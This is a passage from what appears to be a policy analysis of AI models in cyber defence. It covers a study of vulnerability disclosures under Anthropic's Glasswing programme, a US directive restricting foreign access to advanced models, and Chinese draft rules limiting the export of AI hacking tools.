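The first two terms remove lasting differences between firms and changes that affected every firm in a given month. *β* then measures how much more disclosures rose at the firms with access than at the Chinese firms. Mosk found a *β* of 0.784, which means access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2. Before the launch, an average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month, and access added about 36 more a month.

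The extra flaws weren't trivial, since disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Flaws found by the firms' own staff rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. The increase doesn't seem to come from old reports that firms had held back, because the typical time from registering a flaw to publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Software makers took no longer than before to fix the flaws that outsiders reported. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for finding flaws, moved to other companies' code.

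Mosk repeated the calculation as if the programme had launched a year earlier and found no effect, so the result probably isn't just a difference in how the two groups normally develop. The size of the effect is still uncertain. Disclosures by Glasswing firms rose by only about 40 per cent relative to those of 26 large non-Chinese firms, though that comparison ends in May, when the programme had barely begun. Chinese companies disclose far fewer flaws and face stricter rules on disclosure. Anthropic also chose the members, who may have been planning to look for more flaws anyway.

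The evidence on attacks is less encouraging than the main result. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms. But the Glasswing firms disclosed more than twice as many flaws, which would cut the share by over half even if attackers used the same number as before. In Mosk's comparison with large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws that attackers used didn't change. This is good evidence that publishing more flaws didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that it stopped any attacks. The records don't show whether users installed the repairs.

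A few months may not be enough for this kind of work. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. The 13 firms in the study together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take about 21 months, although the pace was rising and other organisations could handle some of them. Each extra month before attackers get a similar model therefore helps defenders somewhat, even if China later catches up completely.

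### The June directive and America's allies

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further than Anthropic had, ordering the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable or Mythos, its two most advanced models. The order covered allied countries and foreign citizens living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

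The Commerce Department authorised release to certain trusted partners and later reversed the directive, so Fable returned to the market. The directive probably did little to hold China back, because Anthropic already barred Chinese companies. Switching Fable off would still have stopped any that had got round the ban from collecting more of the model's answers. The directive also stopped allies from using Fable to defend themselves.

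Woodward and Rogoyski, two British academics, argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that allies have now seen how quickly Washington can take it away. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, pool resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models as a backup. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so an American policy that makes allies nervous about losing access could increase the use of Chinese models, even while it protects the American lead at the frontier.

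Their paper is an unreviewed draft that predicts what allies should do but doesn't show that many have done it. The interruption, which Washington soon reversed, was also much milder than the McMahon Act's long break with Britain. But both measures cut off allies and did little to keep secrets from the main rival.

The American government may soon ask more of the same countries. Semafor relays a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side in AI and stay out of China's AI framework. They will find that harder to accept if they can't rely on American models staying available.

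### China begins to restrict its own models

China is also becoming more secretive. Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg report that its commerce ministry published draft rules in October 2026 that would ban exports of AI tools that can attack vital infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The rules could also restrict the use abroad of language models that China considers "world-leading". Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

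An analyst at the security company TeamT5 told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets. Alibaba may have had commercial reasons too. Companies struggle to earn money from models they give away, and according to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The rules are still a draft, so it isn't clear how many other companies will follow.

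If they do, American developers will lose some of what they now learn from Chinese models, and countries looking for a backup to American AI will have fewer options. The gap will also become harder to measure. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which it could do only because it was able to download the weights. If a Chinese company removes hacking skills from a model before releasing it, hacking tests will make the company look further behind than it is. If it also keeps the full version for itself, it will have a more capable model than outsiders can test, as American developers do now.
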